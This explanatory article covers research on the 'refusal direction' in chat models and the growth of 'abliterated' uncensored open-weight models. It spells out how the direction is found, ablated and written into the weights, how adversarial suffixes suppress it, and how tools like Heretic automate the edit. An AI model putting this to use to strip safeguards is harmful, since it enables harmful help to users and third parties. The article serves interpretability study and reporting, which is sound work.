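# Removing refusal from open-weight language models: the refusal direction, abliterated models, and why removal is so cheap

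## What is refusal in a chat model, and what would it mean to remove it as a drive?

A chat model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it, usually in a sentence or two of apology. Developers train their models to refuse so that people cannot use them for things like planning a burglary or writing malicious software. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, deleted one direction from the internal activations of 13 publicly available chat models, and the models largely stopped refusing. Users have since published thousands of models altered in this or a similar way, which they call abliterated models. It is less clear exactly what the edit removes. It could be something like an aversion to causing harm, a switch between recognizing harm and answering, or a habit of phrasing.

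### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of declining. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The base models gave harmful replies in 68.6% and 85.4% of cases, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the chat versions.

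Post-training makes the difference, and OpenAI set out the classic recipe for it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People wrote example replies to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 to imitate them. People then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scored highly.

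Developers can train refusal into a model through the demonstrations and again through the comparisons. In the demonstrations, they mix harmful prompts, each with a refusal as its target reply, into the ordinary training data. For every example, the objective is to raise the probability of each token of the target reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The objective has no term for harm. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a small share of refusals is often enough: when about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model replies safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

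Comparisons between replies add information about where refusing should stop. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on one of its open models, describes how the company set up these comparisons. For a harmful prompt, the preferred reply is safe and the rejected reply is harmful. NVIDIA obtained the harmful replies either by asking a model directly or by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around refusal. For a harmless prompt, the preferred reply is an ordinary answer and the rejected one is a needless refusal, known as over-refusal. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to both over-refusal and harmful compliance.

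Such training produces a boundary between requests the model answers fully and requests it refuses. That boundary can depend on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, then refused a blunter request for the same information. OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning now multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a seriously harmful reply received no reward however helpful it was. The model could answer directly, give only safe general guidance, or decline with a reason and an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that takes a similar approach. Refusal in this kind of model comes in degrees, so counting apologies will miss some of it.

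### Directions, and how to test what they do

Inside the model, each token starts out as a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second component (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list:

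list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final list of numbers into probabilities for the next token.

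In a chat, software also places fixed markers around the user's request to show where the request ends and the reply begins. The activations (the numbers in the stream) at the closing markers are the last ones the model computes before the first word of its reply. Arditi and colleagues looked at those positions for signs that the model was about to refuse.

A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector of length one. Much interpretability research assumes that models encode concepts as directions. In the standard example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, the step from the representation of "women" to that of "men" is roughly the same vector as the step from "queen" to "king". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the assumption as a formula in which the activation is a sum of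 vectors, one for each concept present. If the assumption is right, how far an activation extends along the direction for French shows how strongly the model represents the text as French. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, though *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same.

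Suppose that activations on harmful and harmless requests differ along some direction. That is only a correlation. The two sets of requests may also differ in topic or vocabulary, and the model may make no use of the difference at all. To find out whether the direction matters, researchers intervene on it. In directional ablation they remove the component of every activation x along the unit vector r:

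x′ = x − (r · x) r

If the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the component along the direction is 3, and ablation leaves (0, 4). Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. In the opposite test, called activation addition, the researchers add a vector along the direction while the model runs on a request it would normally answer.

If ablating a component stops a behavior, the behavior depended on that component, and if adding it produces the behavior where it would not otherwise occur, the component is sufficient to cause it, at least in the cases the researchers tried. They must also check that the model still works otherwise, since a model that produces gibberish does not refuse either. Even passing all these tests does not establish what a direction represents. It might represent the harmfulness of a request, the choice to decline, or the opening words of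 an apology. Deleting it would stop refusals in each case, so the name "refusal direction" describes only its effect.

### Why published weights allow permanent edits

Ablation requires access to the model's activations, and customers of a company-hosted model normally see only its text output. But with an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights, which are the trained parameters that determine how the model produces its output. A person who has the weights can read and change the activations on their own machine.

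An editor can also make the change last by altering the weights, which determine what each component adds to the residual stream. The altered weights keep every component from writing anything along the chosen direction. Arditi and colleagues show that this weight orthogonalization is mathematically equivalent to ablating the direction at every step while the model runs. It needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers. The result is an ordinary set of weights that the editor can copy and publish like the original.

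Developers have little control over an open-weight model after releasing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can easily disable external safeguards such as content filters, and that leading open models tend to trail proprietary ones by only several months. It also says that open models distribute power and are easier to study for safety. Research on refusal directions is an example of such study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no method that gives reliable assurances once people can freely modify and redistribute a model. Developers plan for such modification. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company trained its open models to follow its safety policies "by default", then adversarially fine-tuned versions of the larger one to see how dangerous an attacker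 could make it in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### Dispositions and drives

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whatever produces it. Glass is fragile because it breaks when something hits it, and we can know that without knowing its molecular structure. In the same sense, a chat model that reliably declines harmful requests has a disposition to refuse.

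Calling refusal a drive adds a claim about the mechanism behind it. A drive here means an internal mechanism that pushes behavior towards or away from an outcome across many situations. Hunger, for example, leads an animal to its usual feeding place and makes it search elsewhere if there is no food there. The behavior changes, but it still serves the same outcome. This definition does not require the system to feel anything.

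Removing a model's disposition to refuse may leave a drive behind it intact, just as a muzzle stops a dog from biting without changing its temper. A fall in the refusal rate shows that the disposition has gone, at least for the kinds of request tested. It does not show that a drive has gone too, or that the model ever had one. Removing refusal as a drive would mean removing whatever pushes the model away from harm, and that should affect much more than the replies in which it used to refuse.

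### Three readings of refusal

If refusal is a drive, each refusal is one expression of a general tendency to avoid harm. There is some reason to expect training to produce this tendency, because reinforcement learning scores replies on many subjects, and a general mechanism for avoiding harmful outcomes would help the model score well on all of them. If deleting the refusal direction removes that mechanism, the edited model should also be less inclined to add a warning when asked about mixing cleaning products, or to pick the safer of two plans when the user leaves the choice open. Neither situation calls for a refusal, so a change there would be hard to explain as the loss of refusal alone.

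On the gate reading, refusal comes between recognizing harm and answering. One part of the model represents the request as harmful, and another part uses that information to refuse. Recognition may well come first in training too. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pre-training, before the model was trained to refuse. Over-refusal would then mean that the gate blocks harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue for this kind of separation between recognition and refusal. If they are right, deleting the gate should leave recognition intact. The edited model should still say, when asked, that a request is harmful, and its activations should still distinguish harmful requests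 from harmless ones. Warnings should also survive if they depend on recognition and do not pass through the gate.

On the style reading, refusal is a learned form of reply, like a polite greeting or a bulleted list. The idea goes back to the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" of *LIMA* (2023), that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) fairly criticizes the hypothesis for never defining terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely. Still, the hypothesis has some support for safety behavior. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes to a base model were enough for safe replies, but left a gap on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness.

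The most direct support comes from Qi and colleagues, who forced the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma to begin their replies with an apology and the words "but I cannot". Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, without any safety training. Pre-training had already taught the models how a text that opens with a refusal usually continues. They also compared the chat models with their base models token by token along harmful answers, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. They attribute this to the training data, because people who write demonstrations do not begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse, and to the reward, because a model that already opens with an apology hardly ever produces the harmful opening that a reward model could penalize.

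If refusal is a style, deleting it should remove one way of saying no and leave others that the model learned separately. The model should then show reluctance in other ways, such as vague answers, changes of subject, moral commentary, or instructions that omit the essential step. If refusal is a gate, we should see less of this, because nothing else should hold the answer back once the gate is gone.

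A model could lose a drive to avoid harm and still classify requests correctly, just as a person can know that an act is harmful and not care. So a model that still recognizes harmful requests after the edit may have lost either a gate or a drive. Its behavior when there is nothing to refuse is a better test of which one it lost. Evasive answers are also ambiguous, because they may be a separate style of reply or may come from a part of a drive that the edit failed to reach.

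## How was the refusal direction found, and what does deleting it do?

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso found the refusal direction while looking for a circuit, the set of components inside a model that turns a harmful request into a refusal. They published their first results in December 2023 in a forum post, *Refusal mechanisms*, about the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had found only the rough outline of a circuit, but they had also computed a direction that could switch refusal on and off. That direction became the subject of the 2024 paper.

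### From a circuit to a direction

The post used 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...". Half named a harmful object, such as a bomb, and half named a harmless one, such as a pie. Since the rest of the wording was identical, any difference in the activations came from the object. Arditi and Obeso measured refusal as the model's raw score for "Sorry" as the next word minus its raw score for "Sure".

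They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They saved the model's activations on a harmful request, then ran it on a harmless one and overwrote some of its activations with the saved ones. If the model then refused, the copied activations were enough to cause refusal. They were surprised that this worked at one token in the marker that closes the user's turn, because that token is unrelated to the topic of either request. When they patched the residual stream there, in the early to middle layers, the model declined to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The reply was still about pies, so the patch had changed how the model handled the request but not the topic.

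Much of this signal came from a few attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer's attention component. When the researchers copied the outputs of six heads, the model offered to help with the pie but warned that it could not provide a recipe with illegal ingredients. When they doubled those heads' contribution, the model refused outright. They then averaged the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless requests to get a single direction. Adding it made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it made the model begin to answer a request about a biological weapon. These were single examples, and the post does not report how often either change worked.

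Arditi reported in a comment that the model still refused strongly when the team switched off the six heads, or replaced the heads' outputs on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one. Other components could evidently trigger refusal too. But subtracting the direction had worked, which suggested studying the direction itself rather than the components that write to it.

Arditi, Obeso and three colleagues made that change in April 2024, in a preview of the paper titled *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They proposed that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusal, and adding it should cause refusal. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later commented on the post that the direction had been a fallback idea, which Arditi developed from his partial results on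 the circuit.

According to the preview, other researchers had already extracted directions for many concepts by subtracting average activations, and had used them to steer models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found directions for harmfulness in the model Vicuna 13B, and adding one of them raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had used a refusal direction to change a model's choice between multiple-choice answers, but the direction was not effective at stopping refusals in free text. The new result was that deleting a single direction stopped free-text refusals in every model family tested.

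### How the researchers chose one direction

Arditi and colleagues presented the full study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It covers 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had trained their models to refuse by fine-tuning on example replies, and others had also used comparisons between replies, so a result that held for all 13 models would not depend on one company's training method.

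For each model, the researchers computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then used another 32 of each to choose among the candidates. The harmful prompts came from existing safety datasets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers removed any overlap with the prompts they later used for testing.

The calculation itself is short. At a given layer and token position, let μ be the average activation over the harmful prompts and ν the average over the harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector is

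r = μ − ν

If μ were (3, 5) and ν were (1, 5), r would be (2, 0). Harmful prompts vary in subject, from poison to fraud, and averaging over 128 of them cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. The remaining difference is between the two sets as wholes. It may reflect subject matter as well as harmfulness, since the researchers did not match each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic.

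They computed this vector at every layer and at each token of the markers that follow the user's request. For a model with 32 layers and five such tokens, this gives 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on the validation prompts. Deleting it had to make the model less likely to open its reply to a harmful prompt with typical refusal words, while leaving next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. Adding it had to make a refusal opening more likely on a harmless prompt. The researchers excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might do little more than control which words come out. They chose the passing candidate whose deletion suppressed refusal most.

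The researchers searched for a vector that controlled refusal, then tested whether it still worked on new prompts. For each model, they used a single vector in both tests. The study therefore does not show that every difference between harmful and harmless activations controls refusal.

### Deleting the direction from the activations

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ that directional ablation needs. In the paper's notation, the ablation formula is

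x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

where r̂ᵀx is the component of x along r̂.

Take x = (2, 1, 3) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector r̂ has length one, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component is

r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2

so the part to remove is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and

x′ = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

The new component along r̂ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, as it should be. The first two numbers changed because r̂ is a mixture of the first two coordinates, and the third stayed the same. In a real model, r̂ usually mixes thousands of coordinates, so deleting it changes almost every number slightly and does not switch off any particular neuron.

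Arditi and colleagues apply the formula at every layer and every token position, even though r̂ comes from one layer and one position. If they deleted the direction only once, a later component could write it back into the stream.

Subtracting r also suppressed refusal, but it damaged the model's handling of ordinary text more than ablation did. This is because ablation doesn't change an activation that has no component along r̂, such as (0.8, −0.6, 3) in the example, whereas subtraction makes that component negative, where the model's activations may rarely lie.

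Ablation has a smaller version of the same problem, because harmless prompts may not normally have a component of zero along r̂. Suppose that harmful prompts have an average component of 2 and harmless ones 0.5. Ablation sets both to 0, so it shifts the harmless activations too. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, mentions this offset as a shortcoming of the original edit and points to an affine model of refusal that accounts for it. This is one reason it made sense to include the effect on harmless prompts in the selection rule.

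### Why changing the weights does the same thing

Each attention or MLP component writes to the residual stream through an output matrix W. If h stands for the activations inside the component, its output is Wh. Weight orthogonalization replaces the matrix with

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

and the component's output becomes

W′h = Wh − r̂(r̂ᵀWh)

This is the ablation formula applied to the old output Wh. It holds for every h, so no prompt can make the component write along r̂. The researchers edit the embedding matrix in the same way, since it supplies the list of numbers each token starts with.

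The stream is the sum of these contributions, so deleting a direction from each one gives the same result as deleting it from the total. Suppose one component writes (2, 1, 3) and another writes (1, −2, 0.5). After the edit, they write (0.8, −0.6, 3) and (1.6, −1.2, 0.5), which add up to (2.4, −1.8, 3.5). The original outputs add up to (3, −1, 3.5), which has a projection of 1 along r̂. Subtracting 1 × r̂ from that total also gives (2.4, −1.8, 3.5).

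The internal activations h are the same in both models, even though each component computes them from what earlier components wrote. After the embedding, the ablated model and the edited model hold the same list of numbers, with nothing along r̂. The next component therefore receives the same input in both models and computes the same h. The ablated model writes Wh and then deletes the direction from the stream, while the edited model writes W′h, and both arrive at the same list. The same reasoning applies to every later component, so the two models give identical outputs, apart from rounding.

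The proof assumes that a component's output enters the stream unchanged. Some model families rescale the output first, and Young notes that part of the deleted direction can then still reach the stream. Where the assumption holds, the edit takes a small amount of matrix arithmetic, and Arditi and colleagues estimate the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

### The two tests

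To test the deletion, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests in ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. They scored the replies in two ways. The refusal score counts replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score counts replies that Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier labels as free of harmful content. They used the safety score as well because a reply without a stock phrase may still contain no harmful answer.

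The unedited models refused nearly all of the requests. Deleting the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, and Llama Guard 2 classified many more of the replies as unsafe. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01.

For the addition test, they gave the models 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca and added r, this time at its original length, to the activations at the layer it came from, at every token position. Adding r, which equals μ − ν, moves the average harmless activation from ν to μ, the harmful average. The models then refused requests that they would normally answer. In an example from the April preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

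In the edited run, the model apologized and then, in the second half of the reply, gave harm as the reason. This fits the idea that the vector carries something like "this request is harmful", which the model then uses to compose a refusal. It also fits the style reading, in which the vector only has to trigger the opening of a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal, but their experiments support this only for the requests and conditions they tested. The models rarely refused once the direction was removed, which is weaker than showing that a model can never refuse without it. The evidence that the direction is sufficient comes from runs in which the rest of the model was intact and could turn the signal into a written refusal. Neither term implies that this is the only direction with such effects, and later researchers have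 proposed that refusal involves several dimensions.

Even so, the combination is stronger evidence than the six heads provided, because activating those heads caused refusal but disabling them did not prevent it. A plausible explanation is that several groups of components write along the same direction. Removing one group would leave the others, while deleting the direction would block them all.

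### Jailbreak suffixes and base models

The researchers also looked at whether the refusal direction could explain adversarial suffixes, a jailbreak that doesn't edit the model. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparently meaningless text, found by automated search, that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. In the smallest Qwen model, the researchers measured how closely the activations at the end of the prompt aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was high for harmful requests and stayed high when they added random text, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

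They then examined the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. When a harmful request had no suffix, these heads attended mainly to the request itself. When the suffix was added, their attention shifted to it, and their output along the refusal direction fell sharply. The suffix therefore seems to prevent the refusal signal from forming, as ablation does, but through the prompt rather than a change to the model's internals. The researchers point out that this evidence comes from only one suffix and one model.

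The researchers also measured each base model's activations along the refusal direction taken from the corresponding chat model. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts already differed along that direction, so post-training may have connected an existing representation to the act of refusing rather than building one from scratch. That would fit the gate reading of refusal, but this part of the study shows only a correlation.

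### How much harmful help do the edited models give?

An edited model can have a low refusal score and still answer badly. Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with other jailbreaks on HarmBench, a benchmark whose classifier judges whether a reply carries out the harmful request. They tested Llama 2 and Qwen models on 159 requests. The unedited models complied with fewer than 10% of direct requests.

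The results depended heavily on the system prompt, text that the developer or operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The researchers ran the edited models with their default system prompts, as HarmBench specifies, and also without a system prompt.

| Edited model | Harmful replies with default system prompt | Harmful replies without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
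| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

The edited Qwen models complied about as often as unedited ones did under GCG, an attack that runs a separate search for an adversarial suffix for each request. Orthogonalized weights need neither a search nor a change to the prompt. Results for the edited Llama 2 models varied much more. The two larger versions complied with fewer than 10% of requests with the system prompt and more than 60% without it.

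Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model at some length to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. One explanation for the gap is that the edit removed the tendency to refuse unprompted but left the ability to follow instructions, including instructions to avoid harm. The model families may also differ in how closely they follow any system prompt. Either way, the Llama 2 models could still withhold harmful answers after the direction was deleted if the prompt told them to, so any claim that the direction is necessary for refusal should be limited to prompts without such instructions.

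This result is also evidence about whether the edit removed a drive against harm. Such a drive should operate without a reminder, and the edited model showed little sign of one in these tests. The behavior that remained looks more like following a written rule. But HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it cannot test for a more general aversion to harm.

### What happens to other abilities

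To check that the edit had not damaged the models, the researchers ran standard benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The edited and original models scored nearly the same, with most differences small enough to be noise. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K.

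The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Any one drop might be chance, but that is unlikely to explain all 13.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the score drops because of the benchmark's questions. Many concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a chat model might well decline or hedge, and a hedged reply can count as truthful. If so, the benchmark partly measures refusal, and the edit lowers the score by removing refusals. Alternatively, the direction may contribute to a broader caution that also helps the model resist false premises. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because the drop is too small and the benchmark overlaps too much with refusal.

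The other benchmarks are also limited, because they mostly consist of short questions with known answers and would not detect a change in long conversations or advice. The researchers used several measures of a chat model's coherence because they regard every available one as flawed.

### Limits, and what later models show

Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what the direction means, and according to the April preview, it might have no meaning that a person could state. They also don't explain how the model computes the signal from the words of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal.

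Arditi et al. describe their extraction method as an existence proof that a direction with these effects exists in each model. It doesn't show that averaging is the best way to find that direction, and several steps rely on rules of thumb. Choosing the harmless prompts may be one of the more delicate steps. Young cites a result by Petrov in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones yielded no working refusal direction. If that holds more widely, the method depends partly on the contrast between Alpaca's everyday instructions and criminal requests, and the resulting vector may mix harmfulness with topic.

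The researchers also warned that their findings might not carry over to larger or later models. All 13 models they tested date from 2023 or early 2024, so the near-total loss of refusals is a result about models of that period. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) has since found the same basic effect in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It extracted the direction again in both and found that removing it lowered refusal and adding it raised refusal. The signal was clear in the Llama model but weak and noisy in Qwen3.

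The exact layer and position may matter less than the original selection procedure suggests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from the same layer and position in each of 12 models. Deleting that direction doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in 10 of them. In two models, the shared location worked better than the one chosen for that model.

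The amount of refusal that deletion removes now varies widely between models. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) compared 24 models and found reductions ranging from less than one percentage point, in two Mistral models, to about 48 points, in a small Gemma model. The Mistral family is not immune, though. When Young deleted a single mean-difference direction from Mistral Small 3.2, refusals fell from 73.6% to 28.5% of harmful prompts. The same kind of edit left Olmo 3.1 refusing 68.3%, about twice the figure for its predecessor, and did not reduce refusals in Gemma 4 at all. Young ran each edit only once on these larger models and limited how far it could alter the first word of replies to harmless prompts, so the results may understate how much refusal an editor could remove.

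## How widely are abliterated models used, and what do people say for and against them?

Users of open-weight models began using the refusal direction almost at once. Arditi and colleagues published a preview of their paper in April 2024, and by early June the edit was known as "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a blog post with the word in its title from 4 June 2024, about two weeks before Arditi and colleagues' full paper appeared. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, now lists thousands of abliterated models, and some companies sell access to them. It is much harder to find out how many people use them, and for what.

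### From fine-tuning to automated tools and hosted services

Developers were already making uncensored models by fine-tuning in 2023, before abliteration. Some took a collection of example conversations, deleted the replies that contained refusals, and trained a model on the rest. Lin and colleagues found scripts that identified these replies by searching for 227 stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". Other developers trained models on harmful answers instead.

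Both approaches require a dataset and a training run. Abliteration needs no training, but in 2024 it still required someone who could find the direction in a model's activations and write the code to remove it. In late 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the edit. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report published by WXXI News, Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice says that the job used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He was presumably referring to smaller models.

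10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found no models made with Heretic on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. Before Heretic, developers published about 89 new uncensored models a month, not counting copies. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

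Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of the new models in early 2026, which leaves roughly 150 a month from other methods, also well above the old rate. Some of those may be unlabeled Heretic models, since about a fifth of the originals in the study carry no sign of how their developers made them. But interest in uncensored models was probably growing anyway.

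Until recently, most people who wanted an uncensored model had to run it themselves or go to a specialist website. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found only one uncensored model among 529 models on a large service that sells access to hosted models. Companies have since entered the market. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which also sells access to mainstream models, commissioned an uncensored model from an independent developer. Hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies of it, so a commercial product circulated in the same way as amateur ones.

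At the end of August 2026, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration launched a hosted version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released weeks earlier. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company used orthogonalization to remove refusals and says on its website that it changed nothing else. That claim is stronger than the research supports, since Arditi and colleagues found that scores on most benchmarks changed little but TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models they tested.

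A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. A hosted service can enforce such rules with a filter around the model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can add their own guardrails, but that the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

### Why the counts differ

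Recent counts of these models range from about 6,000 to more than 29,000. WXXI News reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, but does not explain how they were counted. The figure probably includes copies, because it is well above the number of originals that 10a Labs had found by March, even though 10a Labs included models made by every method, not just abliteration.

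Copies greatly affect all of these counts. When someone publishes an altered model, other people compress it by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it needs less memory and runs on an ordinary computer. They publish the compressed versions separately, so one edit can lead to many entries on Hugging Face.

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models in data up to July 2025. They searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models, then added models from a directory and from websites that used them, for a total of 17,104. Many of these had incomplete descriptions, so the researchers mapped how the models and datasets derived from one another and trained a classifier on that network. A model trained on a dataset of harmful content, for example, is probably uncensored even if it isn't described that way on its page.

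Of the 11,598 uncensored models, only 548 were made by abliteration, and about three-quarters were compressed copies. The researchers define an uncensored model as one that lacks safeguards, whether or not it ever had them, so the total also includes some models from which nobody had removed anything. The most downloaded, at almost 20 million, is the original base version of Mistral 7B, which never had safety mechanisms.

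10a Labs reached a similar total, 12,360, but counted different things. It searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything that 15 prolific developers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results, rejecting about 30% as irrelevant and classifying the rest as 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges of several models, and 178 datasets. The originals include fine-tuned models as well as abliterated ones. Nobody compared GPT-5's labels with human judgments, so the error rate is unknown.

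Sokhansanj used search terms to find 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face. The terms included "roleplay", so the count may include some storytelling models whose developers never set out to remove refusals. The security vendor ThreatDown counted 6,644 models whose descriptions include words like "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

The largest and most recent figure comes from CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, which reports more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards in late September 2026. The 10a Labs study found roughly 1,000 uploads a month in early 2026, a rate that would have brought its total to only about 19,000 or 20,000 by then. Either uploads sped up considerably or the later search was broader.

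| Source | Date of data | What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | Abliterated models, method not stated | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Uncensored models of all kinds, compressed copies, some base models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
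| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models, method not stated | Over 6,000 |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

Models labeled uncensored usually answer harmful requests, but they can still refuse. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to a small sample of abliterated models, which answered 68% of them without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for the original models. Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models of various kinds complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models.

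### What downloads can and cannot show

Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the repositories in Sokhansanj's study, though figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. By comparison, a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of users. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time they start a new machine, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. We also can't tell from downloads whether anyone used a model afterwards, or what they asked it.

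Counting repositories gives too much weight to compressed copies of models. Repositories labeled as compressed made up 47.5% of Sokhansanj's collection but only about 10% of the downloads. Many of these copies evidently get very few downloads.

10a Labs argues that the copies still matter because software developers choose models that are easy to install. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, when ready-to-run versions were becoming easier to get. This timing supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

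Most of these applications seem to have small audiences. GitHub users can mark a project they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars between them, or seven each on average.

### What people use them for

These models often run on people's own computers, where nobody else can see the conversations. Evidence about their uses comes from model descriptions, published software, online forums and interviews.

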